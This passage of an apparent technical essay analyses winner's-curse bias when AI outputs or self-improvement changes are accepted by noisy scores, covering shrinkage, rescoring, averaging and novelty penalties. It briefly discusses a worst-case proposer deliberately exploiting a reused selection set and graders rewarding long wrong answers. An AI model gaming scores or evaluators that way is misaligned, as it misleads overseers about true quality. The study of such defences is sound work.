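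The proposer then combines all P features into one change with no true gain. The lucky errors add up in proportion to P, while the standard error grows only with √P. The measured gain of the combined change is therefore about

√(2P ln(Kt/P))

standard errors, and the cutoff has to be at least that high to stop it. With four proposals per round and 10 acceptances in 200 rounds, this is 9.4 standard errors. Even with 2,000 items, if the versions differ on 10% of them, a change would need a measured gain of about 6.6 points.

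Reuse can thus make it harder for the next change to pass, when the current version scored well by luck, or easier, when the proposer learns from earlier decisions. The first effect seems to have been stronger in Hu and Tang's runs, since the measured gains of later accepted changes exceeded their true gains by less than the fresh-item model implied.

Sun and colleagues also built a rule, REUSE, whose cutoff rises at about the necessary rate. It reveals to the proposer only whether a change passed, not its score. It divides a 5% risk of error among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. With four proposals per round, for example, there are 720 ways to accept two changes in ten rounds.

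In 200-round test runs, a Qwen model adjusted a program that classifies forest types. With 2,000 selection items, a loop that accepted any measured gain accepted 390 changes over 30 runs, and 75 of them were false passes. REUSE accepted 97 changes, with no false passes. Yet the final improvement was nearly the same, at 7.04 points for the simple loop and 7.02 for REUSE. The worst change that the simple loop accepted lowered performance by only 0.89 points, and later gains made up for such losses.

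The lower limit on the cutoff is a worst case because it assumes a proposer that deliberately exploits the selection set. The Qwen model apparently did not do this, even when it was given the scores. A McNemar test at a constant 5% level let through only 4 false passes among 193 acceptances with 2,000 items. The limit covers rules that compare a standardized gain with a cutoff fixed in advance for each round and number of acceptances. Its proof uses graded scores, so it may not hold for every pass/fail rule.

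## Correcting scores and moving the cutoff

In the self-improvement loops, testing on fresh items corrected the reported gain, but stricter acceptance rules did not lead to better systems. A developer who uses a cutoff may want an accurate estimate of the quality of the accepted outputs, a better decision about which scores to accept, or higher-quality outputs at the same acceptance rate. Few remedies achieve all three. In the table, the prior is the distribution of true quality in the pool before scoring.

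| Remedy | Honest estimate | Better decision | Better outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Yes, with the right prior | Yes | Only if outputs differ in noise or prior average |
| Subtracting the average past shortfall | Only on average | Often too strict | No |
| A fresh second score, used only for reporting | Yes, unless the scores share errors | No | No |
| Averaging two scores | No | Yes, with shrinkage | Yes |
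| Correcting for the cutoff without a prior | Poor near the cutoff | No | No |
| A penalty for unfamiliar outputs | No | No | Yes, if the grader's worst errors look unfamiliar |

### Shrinkage and the corrected cutoff

Shrinkage replaces each score with the average quality of outputs that have that score, which is m + r(s − m) in the normal model. In the running example, this halves every score. The accepted outputs then have an average estimate of 1.08, which equals their average quality, and the two averages would match at any other cutoff.

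Shrinkage introduces its own bias. As van Zwet and Cator point out, the shrunken estimate is right on average among outputs with the same score, but not among outputs of the same quality. An output of quality 3 receives an estimate of only 1.5 on average. Since a cutoff selects outputs by score, estimates that are right on average at each score remain right on average among the selected outputs.

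To improve the decision, the developer accepts an output when its estimate, instead of its score, reaches the standard c. That requires a score of at least

m + (c − m)/r

which is the top of the doubtful band. In the running example, the cutoff moves from 1.41 to 2.83 and the acceptance rate falls from 16% to 2.3%.

Suppose each accepted output is worth its quality minus 1.41, so that a good output can make up for a bad one. Per 1,000 outputs examined, the original cutoff loses 53 points and the corrected one gains 6. But about 36% of the outputs the corrected cutoff accepts are still false passes, and it rejects about four-fifths of the outputs that meet the standard, compared with a third at the original cutoff.

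If every accepted output has to meet the standard, even the corrected cutoff of 2.83 is too lenient, because an output with that score has only a 50% chance of meeting it. With a grader this noisy, requiring a 90% chance would raise the cutoff to 4.64, which only about one output in 1,900 reaches.

The correction lowers the cutoff when the standard is below the pool average. With a standard of −0.5 in the running example, the corrected cutoff is −1. An output that scores −0.8 is probably better than its score, and its expected quality of −0.4 meets the standard.

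### When shrinkage changes the ranking

If all outputs have the same prior average and the same noise, shrinkage preserves their order, so the top 16% are the same outputs as before and best-of-n returns the same answer. Shrinkage corrects the estimate and the cutoff but can't improve the selected outputs at a given acceptance rate.

Correcting the scores can change their order when the noise differs between prompts. In the earlier pool with two kinds of prompt, reliability is 0.8 where σ is 0.5 and 0.2 where σ is 2. A score of 2 on a low-noise prompt becomes an estimate of 1.6, but a score of 4 on a high-noise prompt becomes only 0.8. The corrected cutoffs are 1.77 for low-noise prompts and 7.07 for high-noise prompts.

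Different prior averages can also change the ranking. With a reliability of 0.5, an output that scores 2 in a pool averaging 1 has an estimate of 1.5, while one that scores 2.4 in a pool averaging 0 has an estimate of 1.2.

### Estimating the prior, and getting it wrong

The developer can estimate m as the average score of the whole pool, including the rejected outputs, and r as the correlation between two gradings of a random sample. With 100 outputs and a true reliability of 0.5, the standard error of this correlation is about 0.075. An error of that size would put the corrected cutoff at 2.46 or 3.33 instead of 2.83, so a few hundred outputs would be better.

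Regrading only the accepted outputs gives a correlation between first and second scores that understates the reliability. In the running example it would be about 0.25, half the true reliability, because the accepted scores are so close together. The slope of a line predicting the second score from the first would still be 0.5, because selecting on the first score doesn't change the expected second score for a given first score. The slope is therefore a safer estimate of reliability when the rejected outputs are no longer available.

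If the two gradings share errors, both estimates of r will be too high. The developer can instead have a better evaluator grade a small sample and use the slope of its grades against the original scores as the estimate of r.

Overestimating r corrects only part of the shortfall. If a developer believed r was 0.8 in the running example, they would set the cutoff at 1.77, where expected quality is 0.88 instead of 1.41. An outdated m is just as harmful. If harder prompts lowered the pool average from 0 to −1 and the developer didn't update m, every estimate would be half a point too high. The cutoff would need to be 3.83 to bring expected quality there back to 1.41.

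Using no prior is equivalent to setting r to 1. In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2008) simulated 100,000 quantities, most of them close to zero, and measured each with noise of standard deviation 1. He then selected the 932 whose measurements were furthest from zero. The usual 95% intervals covered 95% of all the true values but only 65% of the selected ones. Intervals based on the correct prior covered 95% of the selected ones.

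Deciding which pool an output belongs to may be the hardest judgment. Van Zwet and colleagues use their database of medical trials as the prior for any new trial, and find that this largely removes the exaggeration. They expect some people to object that a new trial isn't interchangeable with tens of thousands of old ones. A developer who applies last month's prior to a new model's outputs similarly assumes that the new outputs are interchangeable with the old ones.

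### Why subtracting past disappointment overshoots

A simpler correction is to measure how far past accepted outputs fell short of their scores and subtract the average shortfall from every new score. *Naive Calibration* notes that the UK Department for Transport has used this approach, called reference class forecasting, to adjust the expected costs and construction times of large projects.

The trouble is that the past record contains only what the old cutoff accepted. In the running example, the record at a cutoff of 1.41 has an average shortfall of 1.08. The developer subtracts 1.08 from every score, which has the same effect as raising the cutoff to 2.49. The outputs that pass this new cutoff have a larger average shortfall, so the developer subtracts more:

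| Round | Cutoff | Acceptance rate | Average shortfall in the new record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 16% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 2.49 | 3.9% | 1.53 |
| 3 | 2.94 | 1.9% | 1.73 |
| 4 | 3.14 | 1.3% | 1.82 |
| Eventually | 3.31 | 1.0% | 1.89 |

The process settles where the cutoff equals the standard plus the average shortfall of outputs above the cutoff. This happens at 3.31, which is stricter than the correct cutoff of 2.83. The correct cutoff depends on the shortfall of an output that scores exactly at the cutoff, which is 1.41 points at a score of 2.83. Outputs above that score fall short by 1.68 points on average, because the higher scorers had more luck. Even a developer with records from the correct cutoff would therefore subtract too much and move the cutoff to 3.09.

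Antler and Bachi prove in *Naive Calibration* that, under some technical conditions, the settled cutoff is never below the correct one if neither expected quality nor the expected shortfall falls as the score rises. The running example meets all these conditions. Their own example has a standard of 1 and normally distributed quality and noise, each with a standard deviation of 1. They give the correct cutoff as 2, which is right, and the naive cutoff as just under 2.34, but their equation gives about 2.56. Their 2.34 is the answer when the scores have a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying 2.34 by √2 converts it to the scale of the running example and gives 3.31.

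This overcorrection is still much better here than no correction. It gains 4.6 points per 1,000 outputs examined, while the correct cutoff gains 6 and the original cutoff loses 53. Antler and Bachi also find that, in their example, the naive correction beats taking estimates at face value.

In other cases, subtracting past disappointment from new estimates moves the cutoff in the wrong direction. In the 2022 version of *Naive Calibration*, projects cost 0.4 and return anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. If half of the estimates are exactly right and half are random, the best policy is to accept estimates of at least 0.3, because the average project returns 0.5, which is more than it costs. An entrepreneur who subtracts past disappointment instead raises the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.5, then to 0.525, and eventually to 0.533.

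Subtracting the average shortfall can also leave the cutoff too low. If quality has a power-law tail, the highest scores may have the smallest shortfalls. The average shortfall above the cutoff is then smaller than the shortfall at the cutoff, so subtracting the average corrects scores at the cutoff by too little.

The developer can make better use of the same records by plotting true quality against score. The records contain the correct relation between the two at every score above the old cutoff, so the developer can estimate expected quality at each of those scores instead of subtracting the same number from all of them.

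### Scoring the accepted outputs again

A second score with independent noise doesn't favour the outputs that were lucky the first time. In the running example, the accepted outputs average 2.16 on the first score and 1.08 on the second, which is their true average. With 100 accepted outputs, the standard error of the second average is about 0.13. Rescoring needs no prior and no assumption about the shape of the noise, provided the errors average zero at every level of quality.

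Repeated studies serve the same purpose in genetics. Yekutieli cites a review of 25 reported links between genes and diseases. In 24 of them, the first positive report gave a larger effect than the remaining studies.

The difficult requirement is that the two graders' errors be independent. If shared errors account for half of each grader's noise variance, the second scores of the accepted outputs average 1.62, and half of the shortfall remains.

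Models trained on separate data can still share errors. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show that when one model chooses decisions and a second, trained on different data, evaluates them, both can have the same bias because their training favours simpler predictions. This bias may be small on past decisions but large on the new ones. In their simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no policy could raise employment, yet a standard evaluation that relied on model predictions reported gains of about 60%.

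The first score still contains information, so the developer need not discard it. Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, combine selected genetic results with a second study in a way that removes the selection bias. For a cutoff and two scores with the same noise, let A be their average. Many pairs of scores have this average, but only those with a first score of at least c could have passed. Averaging the second score over all such pairs gives

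A − (σ/√2) λ((c − A)√2/σ)

This estimate is right on average for outputs of any given quality, and it varies less than the second score alone. In the running example, an output that scores 3.6 and then 2.4 gets an estimate of 2.98, almost the plain average. One that scores 1.6 and then 0.4 gets 0.15, because luck probably raised its first score a lot.

### Passing twice or averaging

A developer can also use the second score to select. The obvious rule is to accept only outputs that reach the cutoff both times. The alternative is to average the scores and apply one cutoff to the average:

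| Rule in the running example | Acceptance rate | Mean quality | Mean score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score of at least 1.41 | 16% | 1.08 | 2.16 | 1.08 |
| Both scores at least 1.41 | 6.3% | 1.54 | 2.31 | 0.77 |
| Average of at least 1.41 | 12.4% | 1.35 | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Average of at least 1.88 | 6.3% | 1.61 | 2.41 | 0.80 |

At the same acceptance rate, averaging two scores gives higher quality than requiring both to pass. Requiring both to pass looks better at the same cutoff only because it is stricter. It rejects an output that scores 1.3 and 5 but accepts one that scores 1.42 both times, although the rejected output is probably much better.

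All of these rules leave a shortfall. Once the second score helps decide which outputs pass, selection biases it too, so an unbiased estimate requires a third score.

Averaging also improves the decision. It raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.67, so the corrected cutoff drops from 2.83 to 2.12 and the acceptance rate rises from 2.3% to 4.2%. The gain per 1,000 outputs examined more than doubles, from 6 points to 14.

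When errors are rare but enormous, requiring an output to pass twice can work better than averaging its two scores. In the earlier glitch example, a mediocre output that wrongly receives 10 once and about 0 the other time averages about 5, which passes a cutoff of 4. To pass twice, it would need two glitches, which happens to one output in a million.

### Does selection need a correction of its own?

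Shrinkage doesn't adjust for the fact that an output passed a cutoff, and statisticians have long disputed whether it should. *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) recounts Dawid's 1994 argument that a Bayesian estimate already takes all the data into account, so it stays the same however the analyst came to look at it. In the running example, outputs that score 2 have an average quality of 1. They all pass a cutoff of 1.41, so applying the cutoff removes none of them and leaves their average unchanged.

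Senn illustrated this with simulated drugs whose true effects had a variance of 1 and whose measurements had a noise variance of 4. In 500 runs he picked one drug at random out of ten, and in another 500 he picked the drug with the highest measurement. In theory, each extra point of measured effect corresponds to 0.2 points of true effect. The simulated slopes were 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners.

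The argument depends on the analyst knowing the prior, which is the distribution that the drugs come from. If the prior is known, the other nine results add nothing. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, says that no information leaks from one drug to another. Real drugs often belong to a class of similar compounds whose average effect is unknown, and then the other results do matter.

In one of Senn's examples, the best drug has a measured effect of 3 and the others average 1. With a known prior, the estimate of its true effect is 2. If the drug belongs to a class of 100 with nearly identical effects, the estimate falls to about 1. Any drug with the same result would get the same estimate, so this still doesn't correct for having picked the winner. Answers to the same prompt are like drugs in a class, so a developer who knows little about a new prompt should estimate the prompt's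 average from all of its scores, including those of rejected answers.

Yekutieli identifies a case where selection needs its own correction, even with a correct prior. Student ability and measurement error each have a standard deviation of 1, as in the running example, and a college admits students who score above 0. A professor meets an admitted student who scored 1. The student is a random draw from those admitted, so the estimate of the student's ability is 0.5, the same as without selection.

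In the second version, every student receives a score drawn only from the possible scores above 0. Weak students now pass as often as strong ones, so a passing score is weaker evidence of ability, and the estimate for a score of 1 drops to about 0.1. This version describes a developer who regrades each output until it passes, which keeps every output and selects only the noise, while the first describes a developer who discards outputs that fail.

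The other exception is an uninformative prior, which treats every level of quality as equally likely. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian selective inference*, argue that Bayesian estimates generally need an adjustment for selection to be accurate over repeated use. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, also questions the conventional view and considers an alternative.

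### Correcting for the cutoff without a prior

Conditional estimators use only the score, the noise and the cutoff. They divide the probability of the observed score, for each possible quality, by the probability that an output of that quality would pass. The simplest version then picks the quality q with the highest result, which satisfies

s = q + σλ((c − q)/σ)

The right-hand side is the average score of outputs of quality q that pass. The estimate is therefore the quality for which the observed score would be typical among passing scores. In the running example, it differs greatly from shrinkage:

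| Score | Shrinkage estimate | Conditional estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.74 | 0.87 | −1 |
| 1.87 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 2.08 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 2.47 | 1.24 | 2 |
| 3.12 | 1.56 | 3 |

The conditional correction almost disappears at high scores but grows without limit as the score approaches the cutoff, because even a terrible output, if it passed, would usually score just above the cutoff. Shrinkage, by contrast, subtracts more from higher scores.

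Both calculations are correct, but they estimate different things. Shrinkage gives the average quality of outputs that share a score. The conditional estimator is based on how the score of a single output of unknown quality would vary over the gradings in which it passed. If the prior is correct, the shrinkage column gives the actual averages, and the conditional estimate for a score of 3.12 is 1.44 points too high on average. Without a credible prior, the conditional estimator at least removes the most obvious effect of the cutoff.

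It also makes the estimate depend on where the cutoff is. If the developer raised the cutoff from 1.41 to 2, the estimate for an output that scored 2.47 would drop from 2 to 0.7, although the output had not changed.

*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes an early set of such estimators, published by Zhong and Prentice in 2008. Their best version, which combines corrected and uncorrected estimates, was nearly unbiased except when studies had very little chance of detecting an effect. When that chance was low to moderate, all their estimators varied more than the uncorrected estimator.

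The review also compared newer methods on simulated data with a million genetic variants and on real data about body mass index, height and diabetes. For the real data, it split the participants into two halves and checked the corrected estimates from one half against the other. Conditional methods tended to do poorly, while methods that used the distribution of all results, including non-significant ones, did better. A developer who has kept the rejected scores therefore has good reason to prefer shrinkage.

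### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

These corrections can fail under extremal Goodhart because they rely on how score and quality relate in ordinary outputs. One response is to lower the scores of outputs that look unlike those on which the grader is reliable.

To measure how unfamiliar an answer is, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network's prediction error is small for answers like those it trained on and tends to be larger for others. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's reward and picks the answer with the highest result.

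They tested the method with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, choosing from up to 512 answers per question. The predictor trained only on answers to grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, most of them outside maths. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512:

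| Benchmark | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. It also raised peak accuracy on all three benchmarks. On the two harder ones, however, using the penalty alone and ignoring the reward model worked best. Adding a penalty can't make a misleading score informative, so a developer should include the penalty alone in any comparison.

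Part of the benefit may come from formatting. The prompt included an instruction to end with the answer in a fixed format. In one example, a long wrong answer that did not follow the format had the highest reward out of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, a short correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. Familiarity was a good sign of correctness in these cases, but it might be a poor one where the best answers are unusual.

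Yu and colleagues found that larger predictors matched the reward model's representation more closely, but penalties based on them led to slightly worse answers being selected, apparently because the larger predictors also predicted the representations of unfamiliar answers well. Predicting the output of a random network, an older way to detect novelty, worked much less well than predicting the reward model's representation.

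The penalty also has to be strong enough. In the earlier length example, quality falls by one point for each unit of length beyond 2, while the score keeps rising by one. With a penalty of less than one point per unit, the longest answers would still score highest. A penalty of two points per unit would make the score equal to quality, but a developer could only know this after evaluating some overlong answers.

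The scale of a penalised score depends on the chosen weight, so the score is not an estimate of quality. If the developer picks the weight with the highest measured accuracy, they are again selecting on a noisy score and need fresh items to measure the accuracy they report. The penalty also misses errors that look ordinary, such as an answer that scores well because it uses words the judge tends to reward.
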